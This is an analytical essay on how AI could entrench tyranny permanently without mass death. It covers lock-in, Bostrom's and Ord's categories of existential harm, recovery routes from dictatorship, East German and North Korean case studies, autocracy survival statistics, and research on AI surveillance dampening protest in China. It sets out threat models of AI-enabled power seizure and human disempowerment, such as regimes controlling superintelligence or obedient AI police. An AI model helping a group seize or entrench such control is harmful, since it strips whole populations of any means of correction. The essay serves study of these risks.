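# Irreversible AI harms that need not kill: entrenched power and how to rank it against recoverable disasters

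## How a harm can be irreversible without killing anyone

Artificial intelligence could permanently damage a society without killing its people. A government might use it to watch everyone and arrest opponents before they organise. A small group might use it to seize power and then rule without the soldiers and officials whom every ruler so far has needed. A single company might come to own machines that nobody else can match. Such a harm is irreversible (some writers say "unrecoverable") if the people living under the arrangement, and those who come after them, will very probably never be able to undo it. A recoverable disaster may kill very many people, but the survivors can rebuild and change course.

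Bertram (2026), a political philosopher, wrote *Into the darkness?* for the group blog Crooked Timber in September 2026, after a week of news about AI as a threat to human survival. He does not know how real that threat is, but he worries that humanity will survive and AI will become "a means of endless tyranny". People who want to resist a government have to find one another, argue and plan, and they now do much of this where the state can read it. If AI analyses these exchanges as they happen, the police can arrest the planners before they act. This is preventive repression, which stops opposition before it organises, whereas older police forces mostly punished it afterwards. A household that hides fugitives in its basement would also be exposed, because the extra people change the readings from its heating and "smart" devices, and software that compares the house with its neighbours could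 detect the difference. Bertram adds that people can no longer escape to land beyond the reach of states, because none is left.

Bertram acknowledges that institutions still obstruct some of the leaders he fears and that rulers grow old and die, but he thinks these limits only delay the permanent entrenchment of power.

### Why deaths do not measure the loss

A disaster that ends has a finite cost. However terrible the plague or the war, at some point the dying stops and historians can estimate the total. A bad political order that never ends has no such total. Suppose that each year it costs one-hundredth of what the disaster cost all at once: after a century the two are level, and from then on the political loss keeps growing for as long as the order lasts. (Strictly, the future is finite and so is the loss. But its ceiling depends on how long the future is, and a death toll can never exceed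 the number of people there are to die.)

This reasoning assumes that a year of subjection and a death can be measured on one scale, and that losses far in the future count as much as losses now. Many people reject one or both assumptions. It also calls societies "recoverable" even though the people killed do not recover. But separating a harm's severity from its death toll requires neither assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an October paper on how AI might end or cripple human civilisation, points out that a large and healthy population could remain powerless permanently, while a catastrophe with extraordinary mortality could leave its survivors a workable way to recover.

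### Existential risk and unrecoverable dystopia

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). Victims of an endurable harm can recover or find ways to cope, even if the harm is enormous. A terminal harm either destroys its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

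His examples of terminal harm include some that kill nobody, such as a lifetime prison sentence for a person or permanent enslavement for a people, which he lists alongside death and genocide. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons and "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either, though he grants that such a Reich could be terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecuted. On this scheme, the same Reich would be an existential harm if it covered the world and never ended.

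Bostrom then divided existential disasters into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", human life continues but its further development is permanently blocked. In "shrieks", development continues, but only within a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. "Whimpers" are slow, irrevocable drifts away from everything people value. Two of his cases are tyrannies. One is a world government run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from insurrection. The other is a repressive global regime founded by a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. He thought crunches were much less probable than bangs and gave shrieks a substantial probability, but he presented these as his own estimates.

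Bostrom judges these harms by the potential they destroy, and in 2002 he meant above all the potential to become "posthuman", a technologically transformed successor to present humanity. Someone who hates tyranny for what it does to the people under it may care little about that. In 2013 he broadened the wording to humanity's "potential for desirable future development", as quoted by Kasirzadeh (2024) in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. This version depends largely on what "desirable" means, and Bostrom had already conceded in the 2002 paper that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first saying what is desirable.

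Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave the political case a name. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three ways for humanity to lose its future: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation stands but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books he called one such future "a world in chains". The EA Forum, a discussion site for people in the effective altruism movement, sets out in its entry on dystopia how Ord subdivides the category by asking how many of those living in it want it:

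- In an undesired dystopia nobody wants the outcome. Bostrom's race to colonise space, in which the competitors burn up the resources they are competing for, would fit here.
- In an enforced dystopia some want it and impose it on the rest. The entry cites George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and, outside fiction, North Korea.
- In a desired dystopia most or all of the inhabitants want it, although it is nearly worthless.

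The difference between the last two matters for recovery, because only an enforced dystopia contains people who would end it if they could. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that a dictatorship after the arrival of advanced AI would more likely be a desired dystopia. Most of its inhabitants would probably be artificial beings whose makers chose their preferences, and rulers don't need to spy on citizens they know will never rebel.

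Ord's category covers only harms that affect the whole world and leave the future with almost no value. The permanent subjection of one country falls short of that, but it is still irreversible. In Bostrom's scheme, it is a local and terminal harm.

### Lock-in, and who could still change things

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define lock-in as the point after which an important feature of society, whose long-run outcome was notably uncertain until then, will very probably stay within a narrow range for a very long time. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make lock-in feasible on a scale of millions of years.

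Probability here means the forecast of an observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but still treated things like the weather as random. With this definition, someone who knows much less can say that a given regime is "50% likely to be very stable" and mean something definite.

Ord had defined lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this because it depends on what somebody is able to do, and so on whom one counts and which options one thinks they have. A thought experiment of MacAskill's shows the difficulty. In it, Stalin copies his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Every copy could change the regime, but none ever will. To apply Ord's definition, one has to decide whether a mind made to dislike a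 certain change is still "able" to choose it, whereas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition only requires asking how likely the change is.

The probabilistic wording also has drawbacks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that it does not distinguish between a ruler who rashly locks in his first idea of a good society and a people who have thought for centuries, remain open to argument, and are unlikely to change their minds. Lock-in is therefore not bad by definition, and a permanent guarantee of basic rights would also count as lock-in.

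"Irreversible" can mean at least three things here, and writers slide between them.

Some harms are irreversible because nobody can undo them. Extinction is the obvious example, but this could also happen without deaths if separate groups set off into space in different directions and could never again act together.

A harm can be irreversible because those who could undo it will not. The copied Stalins are one example, and any secure dictator is another. MacAskill counts such cases among the central ones and complains that the usual picture of a trap with no exit leaves them out.

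*Undoing the harm would require people to give up more than they are willing to.* Bertram considers the advice to go off the grid and live by subsistence farming. He expects the state would step in, but people are also held back because many could not survive without modern medicine. Whole societies could end up in a similar position. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until they still have formal authority but have lost the means to use it.

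Showing that nobody can undo a harm takes an argument about physics or technology. Showing that the powerful will not undo it takes an argument about their motives and about the motives of their successors, which are harder to establish. The claim that undoing it would cost too much is the weakest ground for calling a harm permanent, because prices fall and people who are desperate enough will pay more than expected.

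An irreversible loss can also happen gradually, with no identifiable date. Ord thinks of existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, but Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller AI harms could wear down a society's resilience until an ordinary shock causes a permanent collapse. Her argument is about collapse, but tyranny could build up in a comparable way. Entrenchment means the steps people in power take to make their own removal less likely, and lock-in is its extreme form. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a world government that can at first secure its power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty more. If that is possible, the point of no return comes well before the regime can make itself last forever, and people at the time might not notice it.

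### The four recovery routes

Bad political orders have always ended so far, or at least the old ones have. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe four ways this has happened, called recovery routes, and ask what would block each one.

Outside intervention is the most visible way for a regime to end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. The example of other societies can also weaken a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own society because they saw richer and happier ones abroad. A world government, or something close to one, would remove both threats. AI inside one country would do so only if it made that country too strong to invade and isolated it from foreign example.

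The death of leaders can also bring change. Caplan holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when cited, suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both findings can be true. Most dictators lose power in some other way before they die of old age, so ending aging would change little while those other ways remained, but a great deal once they were gone. Medicine might stop human rulers from dying of old age, and AI systems with backup copies need not die at all.

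Social or technical change works more slowly. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This route would close if nothing important were left to invent. It could close much earlier if one coalition were already so dominant that no new tool could help a weak rival overtake it.

A revolt from within succeeds either because the army and police join it or stand aside, or because the rebels defeat the forces that stay loyal. Machines that did the work of soldiers and police and obeyed only the regime would not defect, and if the gap in strength were wide enough, the rebels could not win by fighting either.

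The list is not complete, and its compilers do not claim otherwise. It omits rulers who give up power voluntarily, which MacAskill thinks even a world dictator might do. But it makes a vague fear more specific, because one can ask of any particular case which of these routes AI closes and which stay open. One open route may be enough to end a regime, so anyone who calls a regime permanent has to address all four.

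### Who has to prove what

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, even if people live in comfort. They write that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or to permanent disempowerment. In their view, anyone who claims that it leads to either must explain how the influence becomes harmful and "why available correction mechanisms fail".

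How much influence people have now is easy to confuse with how likely they are to avoid losing it for good. A population with almost no influence today may have a good chance of regaining it. Failure to recover by a chosen date therefore does not prove that recovery will never come.

Their accounting also shows where a bloodless tyranny belongs:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

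Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment after a civilisation-wide catastrophe. The first term covers disasters from which humanity cannot recover. The second includes a tyranny that arrives gradually and without mass death. Under the paper's approach, anyone who drops the second term must openly assume it is zero. The paper gives no numbers for Q or either term.

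The paper's definition fits human tyranny badly because it refers to the influence of "humanity", which is not lost if a small group rules through AI, since a few humans have all of it. The paper leaves open how influence is divided among people, so the definition has to be read as referring to everyone outside the ruling group. The burden of proof also falls on the claim that a state of affairs is permanent. That would be a poor rule for deciding what to prevent, because if entrenchment can reinforce itself as MacAskill describes, conclusive evidence would come too late to be useful.

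By this standard Bertram has made part of a case. He writes almost entirely about revolt from within, which he says would fail because people who cannot talk unobserved cannot organise. A commenter on his post replied that resistance groups in Stroessner's Paraguay had circulated a science-fiction comic in an invented language that the state could not read, but the commenter gave no source, and the censors had no AI. A larger gap in Bertram's account is that the AI finds the conspirators but police still have to arrest them, and police can refuse. He concedes that rulers die. He says almost nothing about intervention from outside, except that the leaders he fears already hold power, or may soon, in several large countries at once.

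## East Germany and North Korea: why one surveillance state fell and another lasted

East Germany and North Korea each began as the communist half of a divided country, and the other half spoke the same language and grew much richer. Both governments watched their people about as closely as anyone could without AI. East Germany's government collapsed within months in 1989, while North Korea's is still in power after 78 years and three generations of one family. Heavy surveillance alone therefore cannot explain why a regime lasts.

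### East Germany in 1989

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was the secret police of the ruling Socialist Unity Party. By 1989 it had almost 100,000 full-time employees and up to twice as many informers, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* (1991). East Germans could assume that colleagues and even relatives were reporting on them.

Estimates of the number of Stasi informers vary. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs had raised the estimate for 1989 from 174,000 to 189,000, a little more than one in a hundred of the country's 16 million people. The Irish Times' *Secret society* gives one informer for every 68 people, a denser network than the Gestapo's or the KGB's, but its total of 250,000 appears to include the Stasi's own officers. The Stasi's files filled 178 kilometres of shelving. In *State Security*, a reader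 from the archive that keeps those files, Münkel describes forty years of "unofficial civil war" by the party against its own population.

The East German government first lost its guarantee of Soviet military support. Soviet tanks had put down a rising in East Germany in 1953, and Soviet troops had ended reform in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, so everyone knew that Soviet force backed the party. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, let his allies know that he would not rescue them this way. The several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers stationed in East Germany stayed in their barracks throughout the autumn of 1989. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way.

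In Leipzig, people who wanted to stay and change the country gathered every Monday after prayers at St Nicholas Church. Police beat and arrested some of them in September, but on 9 October about 70,000 people marched. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. A local party secretary telephoned East Berlin for a decision, did not get one in time, and ordered the forces to pull back, which they did without firing.

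The following Monday's crowd was larger. The party dropped its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. When protesters stormed the Stasi's headquarters in January 1990, they found officials hurriedly destroying files. East Germans voted in a free election that March and joined West Germany in October.

The Stasi knew when and where the Leipzig march would take place, but so did everyone else in the city. It could tell the party who the organisers were, but someone would still have had to give the order to shoot, and others would have had to obey it. Detection would have been far more useful earlier, when the opposition consisted of a few small church groups, and digital tools may now help police act at that stage.

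It is harder to say how much the loss of Soviet backing mattered. China's leaders had no foreign patron in June 1989, and they still ordered troops to fire on protesters. But East Germany's leaders had relied on Moscow for forty years and may never have learned to govern without it.

### North Korea and the four recovery routes

The Soviet Union installed Kim Il Sung, who ruled North Korea from its founding in 1948 until he died in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il ruled until 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong Un has ruled since. All four recovery routes (outside intervention, the death of leaders, social or technical change, and revolt from within) have been at least partly open at some point since 1948.

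In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces overran most of North Korea and nearly ended the regime in its third year, but a Chinese army drove them back. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961 and accounts for the great bulk of its recorded trade, partly because Chinese leaders do not want refugees or American troops on their border. North Korean artillery can reach Seoul, and the regime has tested nuclear weapons since 2006, so an invader would now risk losing a city. East Germany had only one protector and no deterrent of its own. North Korea's regime survived the loss of Soviet aid in 1991, which wrecked the country's economy. But it still depends heavily on China, which could do it great damage if it withdrew its support.

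Two North Korean leaders have died, and neither death opened up the country. Kim Il Sung spent some twenty years preparing his son, Kim Jong Il, for power. Kim Jong Un had only a few years' preparation and made up for it with violence. In 2013 he had his uncle Jang Song Thaek, then one of the most powerful men in the country, executed. Leaders' deaths did help bring change to East Germany, but indirectly, through the Soviet Union. Three elderly Soviet leaders died between 1982 and 1985, which gave Gorbachev the chance to withdraw the Soviet guarantee.

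Social change was harder to prevent in East Germany, where most people could watch West German television every evening. North Korean radios and televisions come fixed to state channels, hardly anyone can use the internet, and people need permits to travel between provinces. Yet the isolation has weakened since the 1990s, when hunger forced people to trade in private markets and traders began to bring in South Korean films from China. Under a 2020 law, people who distribute such films can be sentenced to death, which suggests that the government itself thinks social change is possible.

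Revolt from within would need soldiers or police to join in or stand aside, as they did in Leipzig. North Korea has several security services, including a secret police, an ordinary police force and a separate command that watches the army. They compete, inform on one another and report to Kim, so an officer considering a plot cannot tell which of his colleagues would betray him. The state also punishes whole families for one member's disloyalty. Senior officials have more to lose if the regime falls than their East German counterparts, few of whom went to prison after theirs did.

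Two cases cannot show which of these differences kept the North Korean regime in power, because North Korea has all of them at once. Nuclear weapons cannot have been indispensable, since the regime lasted 58 years before its first nuclear test. Family succession is a better candidate, but Vietnam's communist party has also survived without a ruling family, and Cuba's has survived with power passing only between brothers. North Korea does show that a government can keep all four routes nearly shut for a lifetime using human guards. Those guards could still refuse an order, a weakness that AI soldiers and police might remove.

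### How long autocracies last

Looking at all autocracies is a better guide than two hand-picked cases. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime by its rules, written or unwritten, about which group the leaders come from and who can constrain them. North Korea has therefore had one regime under three leaders. Iran was an autocracy before and after 1979, but its regime ended that year because clerics replaced the Shah's circle.

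Their median regime lasted 14 years. To turn this into a yearly chance of ending, suppose that the chance, *p*, is the same every year. Half of all regimes then survive 14 years if (1 − *p*)¹⁴ = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 4.8%. The expected duration is one divided by *p*, or about 21 years. (It exceeds the median because a few regimes last very long.)

The same calculation works for the other medians Geddes and colleagues report. Two of these, from rival data sets, measure how long a country goes without democracy, no matter how many dictatorships it has in that time.

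| What ends | Median duration | Yearly chance of ending | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military or one-man regime | 8 years | 8.3% | 12 years |
| Any autocratic regime | 14 years | 4.8% | 21 years |
| An unbroken run of autocracy (first data set) | 23 years | 3.0% | 34 years |
| An unbroken run of autocracy (second data set) | 28 years | 2.4% | 41 years |

The last two rows matter more for recovery, because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coercion (a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion) gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Coercion ended more than 80 per cent of the one-man dictatorships that fell. Their rulers have good reason to hold on, because 69 per cent of ousted one-man rulers faced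 exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of leaders from dominant-party regimes. These are raw proportions, and the countries that negotiated a transition may well have differed from the others to begin with.

The yearly chances also have problems, most of which make durable regimes look more fragile than they are. The assumption of a constant chance is false for dictatorships as a whole. Military regimes fail at about 13 per cent a year and monarchies at about 2 per cent. In a group that starts with equal numbers of both, the average chance of ending is 7.5 per cent in the first year. After forty years hardly any military regimes remain, and the average for the survivors is 2.1 per cent, although no single regime has become safer. The overall figure of 4.8 per cent is therefore a fair forecast for a new dictatorship if nothing else is known about it, but a poor one for an old dictatorship.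 Later data by the same team, listed on the page *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, track changes in regimes' characteristics, including how far power is concentrated in one person, which should allow finer estimates.

Some regimes were still in power in 2010, and treating that year as their end would make autocracies look shorter-lived than they are. Conditions may also have changed. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The explanations he examines include better medicine and dictators becoming better at keeping power. If the second is right, the chances of losing power calculated from the Cold War are too high for today.

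If regimes fail at a rate of 4.8 per cent a year, each has about a 2 per cent chance of lasting 78 years, as North Korea's has. Out of 280 regimes, about six would last that long by luck alone if all of them had started early enough, so North Korea's age is weak evidence that it has found some special way to last. It looks less like luck that several communist regimes have lasted so long. Of the 16 communist states that existed in 1988, five soon ceased to exist, Afghanistan fell to warlords and five became democracies, but the old party was still ruling the other five when Geddes and colleagues wrote.

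### Would Stalin still be in power?

Caplan bases his claim that succession did most to change communism on two cases. In extracts from a then forthcoming chapter, published on the economics site Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy. He also asks whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental. If later rulers could learn to manage succession, the short lives of past regimes would give us little reassurance.

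He also sees a dilemma for such rulers. The next leaders must know the outside world, or the country will fall behind its rivals, but what they see there may destroy their faith in the system. For this reason he also fears a world government, which would have no rivals. Gorbachev fits the description well. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* emphasizes that he was born after the revolution and inherited a contest with the West that his country had already lost. Kim Jong Un does not fit it, because he spent part of his schooling in Switzerland and still went home to run the same system.

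Sandberg, however, estimates that dictators, who rule for about twelve years on average, would last only four years longer if they did not age. He explained his method in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He used databases of political leaders to build a statistical model of how the risk of losing power changes with a ruler's age, then estimated how long rulers who do not age would last. The risk is high when a dictator is new and surrounded by enemies, falls as he gets rid of them, and then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting old. Removing ageing makes little difference because most dictators are removed by the people around them.

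Caplan, by contrast, had put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 per cent. An average rule of 12 years implies a chance of losing power of about 8.3 per cent a year, and an average of 16 years implies 6.3 per cent, so ageing accounts for roughly a quarter of the risk. At 6.3 per cent a year, Stalin would have had a 1 to 2 per cent chance of staying in power for the 65 years from 1953 to 2018. Caplan's estimate requires the yearly chance of losing power to be about a third of one per cent, which implies an expected further rule of nearly 300 years.

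So the two men disagree about whether Stalin resembled the average dictator. There is a decent case that he didn't, since by 1953 he had been killing potential rivals for two decades. But neither an average over hundreds of ordinary dictators nor one man's biography can settle the question.

Regimes seldom fall soon after a leader dies in office. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was intact through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when the leader left in any other way. This counts against relying on leaders' deaths for recovery, but it does not refute Caplan's claim, which is about what a regime does to people rather than whether it survives. By the definition Geddes and colleagues use, the Chinese regime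 did not change when Deng succeeded Mao. One year is also too short a window, because China's reforms began more than two years after Mao died in 1976.

A Hoover Institution essay reports a fact that is harder for Caplan to explain. From 1930 to 1985, the people who chose Soviet leaders made only cosmetic reforms to the planned economy, which stayed essentially the same through several successions, including the one after Stalin's death. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Torigian doubts the usual story that reformers won an argument after Stalin and Mao, and describes the power struggles as a settling of scores. Together, this evidence suggests that a leader's death gives a closed regime a chance to change course. Soviet mass killing fell sharply after Stalin died, but free government took another 38 years, and it has not come to China.

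### "It looked permanent until it fell"

Those who doubt that a tyranny could be permanent can cite Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, who said in January 1989 that the Wall would still be standing in fifty or even a hundred years if the reasons for it had not gone away. It opened ten months later. Experts on the Soviet Union also failed to foresee its collapse. *The Modernizing Imperative*, published in The National Interest, attributes this to their idea of an all-powerful state. It argues that because they believed only a handful of leaders mattered, they studied the Politburo, the party's top committee, and neglected civic life.

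The objection is right that a regime can look solid to its enemies, the scholars who study it and its own leader when very few people would defend it, because people under surveillance hide what they think. But a list of tyrannies that looked permanent and then fell cannot include one that really was permanent. If one in a hundred of the 280 regimes had found a way to last forever, there would be about three of them, and in 2010 nobody could have told them apart from regimes that had merely lasted a long time. The record is therefore good evidence that most dictatorships end, but almost no evidence about whether one in a hundred might last forever.

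The better reply to the sceptic is to check each recovery route separately, as *AGI and Lock-in* does. An analyst who did this for East Germany in early 1989 might have noticed that one route depended on what one man, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted.

### The dead of a regime that lasts

North Korea also makes it hard to speak of entrenched tyranny as a harm without deaths. In his finished chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan puts the number of civilians killed by totalitarian governments in the twentieth century at over 100 million. He adds that these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to remake human beings, by terrorising those who might change and locking up or killing those who could not.

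If he is right, a regime that wants only to keep power could kill far fewer people, and East Germany gives this some support. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall, and the Stasi ruined many more lives, but the state did not kill on the scale of Stalin or Mao. It relied on surveillance and the Soviet army.

Rulers whom nobody can remove may also let people die without setting out to kill them. In the 1990s North Korea lost its cheap Soviet imports, floods ruined harvests, and the state rationing system that most city dwellers depended on broke down. The government still kept the army and the capital near the top of its priorities, and for years it restricted where foreign aid workers could go. Neither voters nor newspapers could hold the government accountable.

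Nobody knows how many died. Demographers who work from the country's censuses estimate between about 240,000 and about a million, or between one in ninety and one in twenty-two of a population of some 22 million. Some aid groups put the toll at three million or more, but that figure is less credible because they extrapolated from interviews with refugees, who came disproportionately from the worst-hit provinces.

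North Korea's regime survived the famine. Entrenched power, a harm that need not kill, may therefore still kill a great many people. A famine toll of 600,000, near the middle of the demographers' range, averages about 7,700 deaths a year over the regime's 78 years. That excludes executions and deaths in prison camps, for which no reliable total exists.

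## AI surveillance and protest in China and the United States

The Stasi needed a huge staff to watch East Germany. Software can now do part of that work. China's police have used such software long enough for economists to measure its effect on protest. American agencies can buy equally revealing data, although voters, judges and reporters can still obstruct the agencies.

### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

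In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese police buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces it. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database compiled from news reports, and 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these contracts, 28,023 were for public security and went to facial-recognition companies. In one, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

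Only about a quarter of the events counted as "unrest" are protests. The rest are public demands (for aid or a change of policy, for example) and threats (such as of a boycott). Chinese censors influence what the press reports, but the economists found similar numbers in data from Radio Free Asia.

Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the raw data, that is roughly 18 more events and 0.7 more contracts. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

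This comparison could mislead, because a fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for police technology. The economists therefore used differences in weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people at home in one city but not in another with the same grievances. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. If police also buy more AI after unrest that occurred because of the weather, economic growth is unlikely to be the reason.

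They did buy more, and the estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24, which is the safer figure.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce protest. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison would make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared the effect of weather that favours protest across places, and found that it was smaller where the police already owned more AI. Each additional standard deviation of AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with new cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference. The economists also detected no reduction from AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the explanation is probably not that well-run cities are both calmer and more modern.

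The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the first. In two of the four versions of the basic estimate, the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The economists could treat the weather as random but not the AI purchases, and police chiefs who bought AI early may also have taken other precautions. In average weather, places with more AI and cameras had more unrest, presumably because police bought them where they expected trouble. The study is therefore better evidence that AI dampens sudden flare-ups than that it reduces total unrest.

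A less noticed result is that police departments were hiring fewer officers a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. In Leipzig in 1989, thousands of armed men were ready to stop a march and did not shoot. A police force that needs fewer people has fewer who might refuse to fire on protesters.

The purchases also helped the companies. In the two years after its first contract from police in a restless area, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers, although the program that sorted the software by type of customer was only 72 per cent accurate. Companies with such contracts also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase in an industry where hardly any did.

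The economists call this cycle, in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime pays for more AI, an "AI-tocracy". It bears on Caplan's dilemma, in which totalitarian rulers must either let their successors learn about the outside world or let their country fall behind. If spending on repression helps a country keep up, its rulers have less reason to open it to outside ideas. But facial recognition is only one industry, and the study could not measure whether its growth drew talent and money away from others.

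The study cannot show that AI keeps the Communist Party in power. The party ruled every prefecture in every quarter studied, so the data include no case in which it lost power. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

### Less protest, but not clearly longer rule

Testing whether surveillance keeps governments in power requires comparing countries where some governments fell. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, did this for dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. They combined experts' ratings of six practices: censoring social media, monitoring it, shutting it down, replacing it with state-controlled versions, filtering the internet and shutting down the internet.

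When a dictatorship used more digital repression, its risk of protest fell. Cambodia's government, for example, faced mass protests after a fraudulent election in 2013. It temporarily blocked Facebook, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and gave itself more power over telecommunications companies. Anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to its digital measures.

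Cambodia was typical in combining digital and physical repression. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships with more digital repression also relied more on torture and imprisonment. This weakens the hope that better surveillance will make dictatorships less brutal.

Regimes with more digital repression also lasted slightly longer, but this relationship was not statistically significant. Digital repression can reduce protest without clearly prolonging rule partly because most dictatorships that fall do so in some other way. Of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, protest brought down 16 per cent and coups about a third. Between 2001 and 2017, the share brought down by protest rose to 23 per cent, level with elections as the most common cause, while the share brought down by coups fell to about 9 per cent.

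By a rough calculation, eliminating the threat from protest would make the average dictatorship last longer, but nowhere near permanently. The average autocracy since 1946 has had a 4.8 per cent chance of ending each year, which gives an expected duration of 21 years. If protest accounts for 23 per cent of that risk, eliminating it would lower the yearly chance to 3.7 per cent and raise the expected duration to 27 years. If the government also stopped losing power through elections, which often follow protests, the expected duration would be about 38 years. These estimates combine rates from different periods and assume that the other risks stay the same.

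Heavy digital repression has also failed to keep some regimes in power. At least six of the twenty regimes with the highest average scores have fallen. An American-led invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq in 2003, and rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria in 2024. The other four fell amid mass protests: Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, Sudan in 2019 and Bangladesh in 2024. In all four, the army either removed the ruler or would not save them.

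These governments mostly had crude tools. A government that cuts off the internet does not learn who its opponents are, and it alerts everyone that something is wrong. The ratings provide little evidence about a state that leaves the network running and uses AI to read its traffic.

### Why better tools for both sides can favour the state

The internet also helps protesters reach thousands of people for free, and in 2011 many observers thought this would bring down dictators. The political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu used game theory in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) to study what happens when technology improves for both protesters and governments.

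In their model, an opposition group decides how hard to work at organising, and the government decides how much to invest in preventive repression. If prevention fails, the two sides confront each other openly and the government can only react. The government therefore has two chances to defeat the opposition.

Each side also responds to what it expects of the other. If the opposition becomes better at organising, the government has more to fear and spends more on prevention. But if prevention becomes more effective, organising becomes more dangerous and less likely to succeed, so the opposition does less of it. Dragu and Lupu conclude that technical progress can increase preventive repression and make it more successful, even when the opposition benefits from the same progress.

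A standard formula for contests, which is simpler than their model, gives a similar result. Let *e* be the opposition's effort and *r* the government's, and suppose that the opposition manages to organise with probability

*eᵐ* / (*eᵐ* + *rᵐ*)

Here *m* measures how much effort matters compared with luck, and better technology raises it equally for both sides. Suppose the government has four times as much at stake for each unit of effort. If each side makes the best reply to the other, the government puts in four times as much effort, and the opposition's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 4ᵐ). When *m* is one-half, that chance is one in three. If technology raises *m* to one, both sides put in 44 per cent more effort, and the opposition's chance falls to one in five.

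The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the result depends on which side is already stronger. Technology that makes effort count for more would help the opposition instead if it had greater resources or more at stake. Assuming that the government is stronger is usually reasonable, because most dictatorships are stronger than any single group of opponents. It is less reasonable when millions of people become angry at once, a case that a model with one opposition group that plans ahead does not include.

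### November 2022

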